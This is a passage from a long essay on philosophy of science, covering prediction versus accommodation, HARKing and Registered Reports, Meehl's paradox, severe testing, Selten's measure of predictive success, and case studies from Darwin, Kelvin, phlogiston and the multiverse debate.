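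The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a case in which the timing of a prediction does seem to matter. One person watches 99 coin flips that follow no obvious pattern, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person states the same hundred results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more about the hundredth flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

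Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 flips alternate strictly between heads and tails. Both people will then expect tails next, and we trust them about equally. The order of events is the same as in Maher's version, so it can't have been what mattered. The successful forecast was our only sign in Maher's version that something connects the flips, whereas in Lange's we can see the pattern for ourselves.

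John Worrall has long argued that what counts is how a theory depends on the data. Evidence is *use-novel* for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, whether or not they already knew about it. His favourite example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can pass this light through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands. The pattern then supports "sodium light has this wavelength" only if we already have reason to believe that light is a wave. It provides no evidence for the wave theory itself, because another pattern would have led to another wavelength. If the theory then uses the same wavelength to predict correctly what happens with a single slit, the single-slit result does support the wave theory.

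The walnut prices worked in the same way, since only the second 51 was evidence that prices are fixed. So Worrall's distinction follows from the arithmetic of adjustable parameters. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. In his more careful statements, he asks whether the theorist needed the data, not whether she used them. This removes an awkward feature of the earlier version, which made the support for a theory depend on what its author was thinking.

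Data can sometimes support a hypothesis that someone built from them. Colin Howson describes an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If we draw a thousand tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black, then the hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black is well supported, even though we took the number from the draws. Worrall can accept this, because we already have good reason to believe that the draws are random and that the urn has some fixed proportion of black tickets.

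Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain what can go wrong when scientists fit a theory to data. Measurements contain random errors. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point, but it then copies the errors along with the real pattern and predicts new points badly. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. One safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

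score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable parameters

With natural logarithms, a six-parameter curve scores better than a two-parameter straight line only if the best-fitting curve makes the data at least e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the best-fitting line does.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If we can calculate the scores of both theories, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think she didn't overfit, and we have no such reason in Annie's case.

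I find no case here in which it matters whether the hypothesis or the data came first once we can inspect everything else, though often we can't. Sometimes having the data first is even an advantage, as Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*. A scientist who already has a theory may be tempted to skew the results to fit it, which can't happen if the theory doesn't exist yet.

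### The problem of old evidence

If it doesn't matter when evidence was discovered, Einstein's theory should get full credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, although astronomers had known about it since 1859. But the standard Bayesian formula seems to give the theory none. Everybody knew about the anomaly by 1915, so its probability was 1. When P(E) is 1, the "not E" term in the balance equation disappears, leaving P(H) = P(H|E), so the evidence can't change the probability of the hypothesis.

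Howson's answer is to use the probabilities we would have had if we hadn't known about E. Jefferys and Berger did something like this when they asked how large an effect the rival theories could plausibly have allowed, before comparing them with the measurement. But nobody can say exactly what astronomers would have believed if they hadn't spent half a century puzzling over Mercury, and Jefferys and Berger's figure of 50 arcseconds was open to the same doubt.

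### What happens when journals enforce the custom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a psychology study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If a researcher checks 200 such pairs and accepts any link that chance would produce 1 time in 20, she should expect to find about ten links by chance alone. If she then writes a paper on one of them as though she had predicted it, she is *HARKing*, or hypothesizing after the results are known.

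In a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 Registered Reports published in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

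The 96% figure is suspicious even without the comparison. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that it is at odds with the notoriously low statistical power of psychology studies (the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists). If typical power were 50%, only half of the papers would report support even if every hypothesis were true. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, says that either all the theories are correct or the literature is biased, and that large replication projects point to bias.

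The balance equation shows how little a reader can learn from a report of support in such a literature. The "not E" term can't be negative, so P(H|E) can be at most P(H) ÷ P(E). Suppose a reader gives a hypothesis a probability of 50% and expects 96% of papers like this one to report support. Learning that this paper reports support can raise her probability to 52% at most. If she expected support in only 44% of cases, the equation would set no such limit. Even at 96%, she can learn more from the paper's details, such as its sample size.

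The gap between 96% and 44% reflects more than HARKing. Registered Reports also stop journals from rejecting papers because their results are negative, and they give researchers less reason to leave such results unpublished. Psychologists may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the rate of support without any change in honesty. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and conclude only that reduced bias plausibly accounts for part of the gap. Comparing otherwise similar papers would help, and O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to build a database of Registered Reports and closely matched ordinary papers.

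### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the focus on predictions misses what makes a theory good. In his view, a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can change its parts and still account for the facts. *Hard-to-Vary Explanations* summarizes his main example, the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld. Another god or another bargain would have explained winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans away from the sun for part of the year. This also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter, and no adjustment to the angle of the tilt could change that.

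The myth and the tilt both imply that winter will return to Greece every year, so testing that prediction can't distinguish them. Deutsch's criterion can, even before anyone runs a test. In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, Deutsch (2016) argues that scientists reject most theories as bad explanations, without ever testing them. One of his three marks of a bad explanation is that it "could easily be adapted to account for anything".

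He applies this to the Duhem-Quine thesis, which he accepts. It doesn't worry him, because there may be endless ways to escape a refutation but hardly any of them are good explanations. When physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, the only good explanation was a badly attached optical cable, and nobody came up with a good one that involved new laws of physics.

Some readers think the hard-to-vary criterion is just Occam's razor. *The worldview of David Deutsch* argues that a hard-to-vary explanation is one with no redundant parts. A commenter in *David Deutsch*, an online discussion of one of his talks, gives a good counterexample to the idea that simplicity is enough. The claim "Everyone just acts in his own interest" is simple and has no redundant parts, but it is easy to vary, since "Everyone is really an altruist" explains the same behaviour equally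 well. A Bayesian can still account for this, because a claim that fits any behaviour has to spread its probability over all possible behaviours.

Bayesians can also explain part of what is wrong with the myth. If a hundred gods would have fit the story equally well, the version with Persephone gets only a hundredth of the probability of "some god causes winter". But this counts only against the particular version. A Bayesian still has to judge the claim that some god causes winter by its prior and its predictions, whereas Deutsch would dismiss it along with all its versions.

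Deutsch rejects the translation into probabilities because he denies that evidence can make a theory probable at all. This leaves him without a way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and two scientists may disagree about it in good faith. He accepts that, and he doesn't think anyone can define explanation once and for all, because people keep inventing new kinds. One example he gives is Darwin's, which didn't involve predicting future species from past ones.

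## Darwin's theory as a test of the strict standard

Darwin's theory also led Yudkowsky to call his own standard too strict, because the theory was right even though it initially came nowhere near concentrating its probability on specific advance predictions. Yudkowsky notes that when Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced natural selection in 1858, it made no quantitative predictions, was hard to refute, and mostly explained facts that naturalists already knew. He adds that it had no mechanism, since nobody knew about DNA, and that it seemed to contradict the physics of the day.

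He suggests calling a theory like this *semitechnical*, because its predictions are often right but not precise or quantitative. For example, Darwin's theory implies that the birds on an island will usually resemble those on the nearest mainland, but it doesn't predict how closely.

The missing mechanism caused trouble for Darwin's theory. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that a new variation in a single animal would soon disappear, because its descendants would breed with normal animals. If offspring are an average of their parents, an advantage shrinks to a half after one generation, a quarter after two, and less than a thousandth after ten. The full answer is that parents pass on genes whole, and the genes don't blend. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas had already provided evidence for this, but biologists overlooked them until 1900.

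Loose theories are also easy to misapply. Yudkowsky notes that as late as the 1960s some biologists thought evolution worked "for the good of the species", which the best theorists knew was wrong. Opponents can misapply them too. A friend once told him that sudden changes in the fossil record showed a flaw in evolutionary theory. Yudkowsky began defending the theory, then realised that, as he understood it, it didn't predict whether change should be smooth or jerky.

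### Kelvin and the age of the earth

The conflict with physics was about time. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin estimated that the sea had taken about 300 million years to carve out the Weald, a valley in southern England. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, calls this Darwin's only quantitative statement about geological time. Darwin based the estimate on a rough guess about erosion, not on natural selection. A reviewer attacked it within a month, and Darwin cut it from the third edition. But he still thought evolution needed an enormous amount of time.

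William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought he could show that there hadn't been enough time for Darwin's theory. He assumed that the earth began as hot rock at about 3,900 °C throughout and had been cooling from the surface inwards. As the cooled layer thickens, the rate at which temperature rises with depth falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed. Measurements suggested a rise of about 36 °C per kilometre. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), this gave Kelvin an age of between 24 million and 400 million years. If an earth 4.5 billion years old had cooled this way, the rise would be only about 5 °C per kilometre.

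Kelvin's calculation of the sun's age seemed to support his answer. The only plausible source of the sun's heat known at the time was the energy released when gravity pulled its matter together, and he calculated that this could last for 100 million years at most. He later reduced the figure to about 20 million.

Yudkowsky treats the great age of the earth as a vague prediction of evolutionary theory. Darwin did call Kelvin's views on the earth's age "one of my sorest troubles", but Burchfield's history makes it doubtful that the theory predicted a great age. In 1870 Wallace published a way to reconcile natural selection with Kelvin's limit of 100 million years. He adopted a theory that ice ages come when the earth's orbit is most elongated. For the last 60,000 years the orbit had been unusually close to a circle, so the climate had been stable and species might be changing unusually slowly.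 Wallace therefore dated the start of the Cambrian period, the time of the oldest plentiful fossils, to 24 million years ago, where the geologist Charles Lyell had put it at 240 million. That left three-quarters of Kelvin's 100 million years for earlier evolution.

Darwin was never really convinced, and he pointed out that nobody knew how fast species change. This was a fair defence, but a theory that specifies no rate of change can't specify a minimum age for the earth either. The age that geologists later found therefore gives natural selection little support.

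In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, published an objection that should have settled the matter for the earth. He accepted Kelvin's mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves as slowly through the deep interior as through rock near the surface. If the interior can flow, it carries heat upwards and keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for much longer. If the earth was a well-mixed fluid under a solid lid 50 kilometres thick, the measured gradient was consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

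Kelvin knew from studies of tides that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the earth are as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. He compared it with cobbler's wax, which Kelvin had used in a demonstration where bullets sank through a solid-looking layer over several months. Kelvin missed the point in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, where he took Perry to be relying chiefly on the idea that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, and replied that there was no ground for it.

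England, Molnar and Richter argue in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* that Kelvin's estimate would hardly have changed if he had known that radioactivity heats the earth from inside. They therefore reject the many accounts that attribute his error to not knowing this. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, where radioactivity produces too little heat to make much difference. Radioactivity mattered because it let geologists date rocks directly, and they now put the earth's age at about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin's error about the sun did come from not knowing its source of energy, which is nuclear fusion.

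Kelvin estimated the earth's age at 24 million to 400 million years, a range that allowed for uncertainty about the temperature gradient and the conductivity of rock. His derivation was precise, but the range didn't allow for the possibility that his assumptions about the earth were wrong, and the true age is more than ten times his upper limit.

Suppose a biologist in 1868 was 90% sure of natural selection and 70% sure of Kelvin's assumptions, had independent reasons for each, and then learned that they couldn't both be true. Ruling out that combination leaves her 73% sure of natural selection and 19% sure of Kelvin's assumptions. If she had started out 99% sure of Kelvin's assumptions, she would have ended up only 8% sure of natural selection. The precision of Kelvin's answer matters only because a vaguer answer might not have conflicted with natural selection.

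### The moth with the long tongue

Nineteenth-century evolutionists predicted new facts as well as explaining known ones. In 1862 Darwin predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue about eleven inches (28 cm) long, because an orchid there, *Angraecum sesquipedale*, keeps its nectar at the bottom of a very long tube. Nobody knew of such a moth on the island, and some people ridiculed him, according to The Independent's *The Madagascar orchid and the extraordinary moth that goes with it*. The National Botanic Gardens of Ireland's *Charles Darwin and the theory of Natural Selection* quotes Wallace urging naturalists to look for the moth as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. In 1903 entomologists described a Madagascan moth with a 25 cm tongue.

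The prediction was less risky than it sounds. Gizmodo reports that Wallace already knew of an African hawkmoth with a tongue seven and a half inches long, and thought two or three more inches would be enough. The Madagascan moth turned out to be a close relative. The prediction also had no deadline, so a fruitless search couldn't have refuted it.

The moth is also weak evidence for natural selection in particular. A naturalist who believed that God had fitted flowers and insects to each other would have expected it too, so the likelihood ratio between that belief and Darwin's theory was close to 1. The discovery was mainly evidence against the view that the tube had no function. For more than a century, people also assumed that this moth pollinated the orchid, although nobody had seen it visit one (Arditti, Elliott and colleagues, 2012, *‘Good Heavens what insect can suck it’*).

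The orchid weakens Yudkowsky's counterexample only a little. Darwin made a definite prediction in advance, but he got the predicted length by measuring a flower, and natural selection still had no quantitative model.

### How imprecise predictions add up

If a theory seldom makes predictions as definite as the moth, most of its support has to come from a large number of weaker ones. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is guessing gives each answer 50% and scores −1 bit by the logarithmic rule. A theory that gives its answer 80% scores −0.32 bits when it is right and −2.32 when it is wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, its average score is

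0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) = −0.72 bits

It therefore gains about 0.28 bits per question over guessing. This seems negligible, but it accumulates quickly.

| Independent predictions | Number right | Gain over guessing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2.8 bits | 7 to 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 5.6 bits | 47 to 1 |
| 50 | 40 | 13.9 bits | about 15,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 80 | 27.8 bits | about 230 million to 1 |

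For comparison, the model that assigned 90% probability to a walnut price ending in 51 gained 6.5 bits over the ignorant model each time it was right. A hundred loose predictions add up to slightly more than four such gains.

The gain depends on the theory's accuracy. If the theory claims 80% but is right only 70% of the time, a hundred predictions favour it over guessing by only about 220 to 1, and if it is right less than about 66% of the time, they favour guessing. The predictions must also be independent. If they come in ten groups of ten, and the predictions in each group are either all right or all wrong, the hundred count as only ten.

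Doing better than guessing is also a weak test, because rival theories can pass it too. Suppose that species descend from common ancestors but change mainly because offspring inherit the effects of their parents' habits. Island birds would still resemble their mainland neighbours, so this theory would share many of Darwin's correct predictions. Such predictions can therefore provide very strong evidence for common descent over separate creation, but little evidence about whether natural selection caused species to change.

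The historical record fits this better than Yudkowsky's claim that scientists "flocked" to natural selection. Burchfield shows that Kelvin objected to natural selection, not to evolution as such, chiefly because natural selection relied on chance and left no room for design. He pressed the argument about time because scientists could test it. Darwin himself gave a larger role to the inherited effects of use and disuse in his fifth edition, partly so that evolution could happen faster. The theory's quick success is therefore better evidence that scientists could recognise evolution as a good loose theory than that they could recognise natural selection as one.

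### Did phlogiston forbid anything?

Yudkowsky's example of a bad loose theory is phlogiston, the substance supposedly released by burning. He calls the theory "a disguised hypothesis of zero knowledge". He says chemists couldn't use it to predict the result of a reaction, or even to say what they didn't expect to see. They watched a flame go out in a closed container and then said the air must be saturated with phlogiston.

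The philosopher Hasok Chang disagrees. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he describes a successful prediction that the chemist Joseph Priestley made in 1783. A metal that burns or rusts leaves a powder called a calx, which chemists took to be the metal without its phlogiston. Priestley thought that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston, so he predicted that heating a calx in it would turn the calx back into metal. He used a large lens to heat lead calx in a jar of the gas. The calx became lead, and the gas gradually disappeared, as if the metal were absorbing it.

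Antoine Lavoisier then explained the same result without phlogiston. He said the calx had released oxygen, which had combined with the inflammable air to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he hadn't noticed that more had formed. When he repeated it over mercury, he found the new water. He responded by adopting Henry Cavendish's view that inflammable air was a compound of water and phlogiston.

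Chang points out that Lavoisier's theory had failures too. Lavoisier believed that oxygen makes things acidic, so he repeatedly tried to obtain an acid by burning inflammable air. He also expected chemists to extract oxygen from what is now called hydrochloric acid, which contains none. Chang doubts that either theory clearly fitted the evidence better at the time.

Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to side with Lavoisier, if we include reasons to trust particular experimenters. He also denies that phlogiston's supporters ever shared a single system. Boantza and Gal (2011), in *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, find that its late defenders had come to use the word for a whole set of assumptions and laboratory practices rather than for one hypothesis about burning.

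This helps explain how Yudkowsky and Chang can both have a point. Particular versions of the phlogiston theory ruled out a lot. Richard Kirwan, for instance, claimed that inflammable air and oxygen could combine to form "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), and he abandoned the theory in 1791 because he knew of no decisive experiment that showed this. But the broader claim that some version of the theory was true ruled out very little, since a chemist who gave up one version could move to another.

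Biologists have also revised evolutionary theory, so revision alone can't be the fault. Later versions are stricter and now include quantitative predictions about how quickly the DNA of separate species should diverge. The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that after 1783 supporters of the phlogiston theory only adjusted it to fit awkward findings and made no successful new predictions. Chang accepts much of this but replies that Lavoisier's side made hardly any either.

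### The loose theories that nobody remembers

Darwin's theory is a biased example, because people remember it for having been right. Suppose scientists proposed 1,000 loose theories, of which 50 were true, and later generations remember 40 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. Two-thirds of the remembered theories would then be true, although only 5% of all the loose theories were.

A few failed theories are famous enough to be remembered. One is vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force that ordinary matter lacks. Yudkowsky quotes Kelvin, a supporter, who wrote that biologists were returning to "a vital principle". Kelvin was evidently willing to accept a loose theory when he liked it.

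People forget failed precise theories too, unless someone as eminent as Kelvin proposed them. To find out how much more often precise theories turn out to be true than others, historians would need a list of theories compiled before anyone knew which were right. Darwin's success shows that a rule of rejecting every theory without precise predictions would have rejected a true one, but without such a list we can't know how many false ones the rule would also have rejected.

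## What psychology, economics and physics accept in practice

Most theories that psychology journals publish do not make precise predictions. Most psychological theories are verbal, according to *An Automata-Based Method to Formalize Psychological Theories* (2025), and it is hard to derive precise predictions from them. They typically predict only a direction, for instance that people will remember more words in a quiet room than in a noisy one, but not how many more.

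### Meehl's paradox

The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that better experiments make a prediction easier to pass when it gives only the direction of a difference. A physical theory usually predicts a number, and more accurate measurements leave less room for error around that number, so a false theory is more likely to fail.

Psychologists usually test a directional prediction by trying to reject the *null hypothesis* that there is no difference at all. They call a difference *significant* if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than 1 time in 20. Meehl argued that the null hypothesis is almost always false. Even a father's religion is probably related to how quickly his child can name colours, because religion is related to social class, and class to vocabulary. In data on over 55,000 Minnesota high school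 seniors, Meehl and David Lykken compared 45 variables, including birth order, religion and interest in woodworking, and found that 91% of the pairs were significantly related.

Meehl then imagined drawing a theory at random from one urn and an experiment from another. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, but a large enough study will find some difference, and half the time that difference will be in the predicted direction. Passing such a test is about as impressive as correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

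The table gives an invented example with two worthless theories. One predicts that group A will score higher than group B, and the other that it will score exactly 0.2 standard deviations higher. The true difference is unrelated to either prediction and varies between studies around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first theory passes if A scores significantly higher, and the second if the result doesn't differ significantly from 0.2.

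| People in each group | Directional theory passes | Numerical theory passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 85% |
| 100 | 17% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.7% |

Meehl concluded that as experiments improve, a successful test gives a psychological theory less support. Measured by likelihood ratios, this is true of some theories but not all. If a theory predicts only the direction of an effect, a successful test favours it over a worthless theory by at most about 2 to 1, however small the study. This is because the worthless theory predicts the right direction half the time, and when it does, it passes as often as the true one. Adding participants doesn't weaken this evidence, and it makes a failed test much stronger evidence against the theory.

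The paradox does apply when a theory implies a large effect and psychologists check only its direction. Suppose a theory implies a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With 20 people in each group, the theory would pass 81% of the time, compared with 8% for a worthless theory, so a pass favours it by about 10 to 1. With a million people in each group, a pass favours it by only 2 to 1. The small study is a stricter test by accident, because only a large difference would be significant with so few people.

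### Making directional predictions stricter

One solution is to state in advance how large the effect has to be. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) does this for a theory which predicts that instructions to reason will worsen performance under a certain kind of uncertainty. Under its plan, the prediction counts as false if the data show with more than 95% probability that the instructions don't hurt performance. It also counts as false if performance drops by less than three percentage points, because the theory predicts a drop large enough to matter for a decision. A drop of between three and six points is inconclusive.

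Witte, Stanciu and Zenker argue in *Predicted as observed?* that a theory has to predict an effect of a specific size, since otherwise nobody can check whether the prediction agrees with the observed average. They apply this to precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, and conclude that the evidence is too weak for a predicted effect of 0.2 standard deviations to count as adequate.

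Andrew Gelman doubts that psychologists can meet such a standard. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), he accepts the paradox but doesn't want psychologists to write theories like those in physics. He calls the strong models that social scientists already have "gross oversimplifications" that nobody expects to fit. He would rather they build the best model they can and improve it as more data show where it fails. When a reader asked why psychologists shouldn't test strong models anyway, since models in every field simplify, Gelman replied that too many things are going on in a person's head.

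That is a good reason to expect exact predictions about people to fail, but not to predict only a direction. A psychologist who can't predict a value of exactly 0.2 may still be able to predict one between 0.1 and 0.4. Another reader of Gelman's post fairly pointed out that directional predictions can be a strong test if the opposite result is a real possibility. If half of therapists expect a treatment to help and half expect it to harm, the direction of its effect is worth knowing.

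A theory can also make many directional predictions. *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* (Leventhal, 1994) defends this solution and attributes the weak support to directional predictions themselves, not to significance tests. A worthless theory has 1 chance in 1,024 of getting ten independent directions right. But Meehl's Minnesota data show why psychologists can't assume the results are independent. If social class affects all ten, a theory might get them all right through one lucky guess.

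Some researchers now write psychological theories as computer programs. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that compares two such theories at a time. Each theory comes with a proposed experiment, and the system simulates the result under both theories and compares the two simulated numbers with the real one. Each theory therefore yields a definite prediction, though the programs also have adjustable parameters.

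### Why a good fit may show little

Psychologists have been fitting equations with adjustable parameters to their data for decades. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler called it a mistake to believe a theory because it fits closely. They said readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was plausible.

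Suppose a theory of learning has three adjustable numbers and can fit any curve that rises quickly and then levels off. It fits the scores of students who practise typing for a month. If the scores vary so much that a straight line would fit them too, the data haven't really tested the theory. Even if the scores are very precise, the fit shows little. The theory rules out a falling curve, but nobody expected one, because nearly everyone who practises a skill improves quickly at first and slowly later.

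Bayesian averaging over all parameter settings already penalises the theory for its flexibility. But it can't show whether a falling curve was plausible unless we compare the theory with a rival that predicts one.

Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three from psychology and three from other fields, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler called the psychological examples flawed and the other three good practice, since it was easy to see how the data might have contradicted those theories. This is consistent with what they had said before, but it makes their historical claim hard to refute, because they can count any successful theory that data could clearly have contradicted as good practice rather than as a counterexample.

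### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, who defended the eclipse astronomers, more generally requires claims to pass what she calls *severe* tests. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises her view, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have found a flaw if there had been one.

The same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Suppose a memory course raises scores by an average of 3 points, and the standard deviation of this estimate is 1 point. If the course had no effect, a study like this would have given a lower result about 99.9% of the time, so "the course raises scores" has passed a severe test. If the true effect were 2 points, the result would have been lower 84% of the time, so "by more than 2 points" has passed a fairly severe test. If the true effect were 4 points, the result would have been lower only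 16% of the time, so "by more than 4 points" has not passed a severe test. The study also doesn't test any explanation of why the course works. People who have taken a memory course may simply try harder, and the study could not have detected that.

A prediction of no difference can look strict even when it is unlikely to be refuted. *Position* (2025) criticises studies that give a human personality test to an AI language model, find no significant difference between its average score and people's, and conclude that their personalities match. Such a study is unlikely to give a clearly negative result even if it's a mistake to attribute personality traits to the model.

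Bayesians usually approve of the same tests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that Popper was right to value severe tests and that a successful risky prediction has a large Bayes factor. But Mayo doesn't need a prior to deal with the rigged coin. A hypothesis made up to match the flips was bound to fit them, so the fit isn't a severe test. The weakness of her approach is that a test can be severe only for errors it could detect, and scientists may not have thought of the one they are making.

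### Scoring strictness and accuracy together

Meehl wanted theories to earn credit by predicting what would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence", as the reading notes *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) explain. In 1990 he proposed an index for this. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the formula:

index = (1 − error ÷ plausible range) × (1 − width of prediction ÷ plausible range)

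The error is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the predicted range, or zero if the result falls inside that range. For IQ scores, Meehl suggested a plausible range of 55 to 145, or 90 points.

| Predicted IQ | Actual IQ | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 111 to 114 | 113 | 0.97 |
| 111 to 114 | 120 | 0.90 |
| Above 100 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 100 | 145 | 0.50 |

In the second and third rows, a narrow prediction that just misses gets more credit than a correct prediction that allowed half the range, as Meehl intended. This seems right, since someone who predicts 111 to 114 and sees 120 probably knows something about the subject.

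The last row shows that the index rewards precise predictions even from people who have no idea what will happen. Someone who always predicts exactly 100, the middle of the range, scores at least 0.5, which is the most that someone who predicts only a direction can score. If every outcome in the range were equally probable, the person who always predicts 100 would average 0.75.

The economist Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for work on game theory, proposed a measure that avoids this. In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991), he defined it as

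measure = share of observations that fit the theory − share of possible outcomes that the theory permits

A theory that permits every outcome fits every observation, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A theory that permits a tenth of the outcomes, chosen at random, should fit about a tenth of the observations, so it also scores about 0.

Suppose 100 people each spend 12 dollars a day on apples and bread. On Monday apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed. A basic economic theory says that people have stable preferences and prefer more to less. It forbids only spending less than a third of the money on apples on Monday, when they are cheap, and more than two-thirds on Tuesday, when they are expensive. Someone who buys two apples and five loaves on Monday, then five apples and two loaves on Tuesday, breaks this rule. On either day she could have bought the other day's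 shopping for 9 dollars, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

If people divided their money at random, a third would spend that little on apples on Monday and a third would spend that much on Tuesday, so one in nine would do both. The theory therefore permits 8/9, or 89%, of the possible outcomes. The table uses invented results to compare it with a stricter theory.

| Theory | Shoppers who fit | Outcomes permitted | Selten's measure |
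|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | 95% | 89% | 0.06 |
| People spend 40% to 60% on apples each day | 50% | 4% | 0.46 |

The stricter theory scores much higher on Selten's measure, although it is wrong about half the shoppers. It is more useful for predicting what people buy, but false as a claim about everyone. The measure can therefore rank theories that we treat as rough guides, but it doesn't show which of them to believe.

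The measure also depends on how we count the possible outcomes. If hardly anyone spends less than a third of their money on either food, the theory of stable preferences forbids almost nothing that people might actually do, and even 89% is too low.

Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied Selten's measure to Spanish household budgets in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011). Most households' purchases fitted the theory of stable preferences, but random purchases would have fitted it nearly as often. Economists had long treated high pass rates on this kind of test as support for the theory.

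Economists may also keep theories after tests go against them. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) cites "disturbing evidence" of this from Jörg Ankel-Peters, Nathan Fiala and Florian Neubauer, and remarks that if economic theories can't be falsified, they "might as well be fairy tales". Ankel-Peters and his colleagues studied critical comments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. Even comments that identified serious problems did not reduce citations of the original papers. This shows that economists often ignore criticism, but not that their theories are unfalsifiable, since a critic can't find a serious problem in a study's results unless the results could have come out differently.

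### The dispute over the multiverse

Physicists have the best record of making exact predictions, but they have long argued in public about whether to relax that standard. The argument concerns string theory and the multiverse. String theory proposes that all particles are tiny vibrating strings. It requires extra dimensions of space, which by a common estimate can curl up in 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each with different physical laws. The multiverse is a collection of regions that we can never observe and where the constants of physics may differ. Many versions of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, imply that a multiverse exists.

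In December 2014 the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk published *Defend the Integrity of Physics* in *Nature*. They objected to colleagues who thought a sufficiently elegant theory needn't pass experimental tests. They wanted to ask every theorist what evidence would persuade them to give up their theory. If the answer was "none", Ellis and Silk said, the theory wasn't scientific.

Some physicists reply that this is the wrong question to ask about the multiverse. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) argues that the multiverse is a consequence of theories that we can test in other ways, not a theory itself. General relativity similarly describes the inside of black holes, which no one outside can observe, and physicists accept it because of its successes elsewhere. This is a good reply if the theory that implies the multiverse has passed severe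 tests. String theory hasn't, and physicists disagree about whether inflation has.

That disagreement became public in 2017, when Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued in *Scientific American* that inflation is so flexible that no observation could refute it. Thirty-three physicists, including Stephen Hawking and four Nobel laureates, signed a reply. They said that inflation is a family of models, many of which make definite predictions, and that observations had already ruled some of them out.

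Both sides were partly right. One of the simplest models of inflation predicts that gravitational waves from the early universe should be about 13% as strong as the variations in density, by the usual measure. In 2021 the BICEP/Keck telescopes at the South Pole set an upper limit of 3.6%, which rules that model out. But other models predict 0.3% or much less, so no such limit could refute every model of inflation. The claim that some version of phlogiston theory was true had the same problem.

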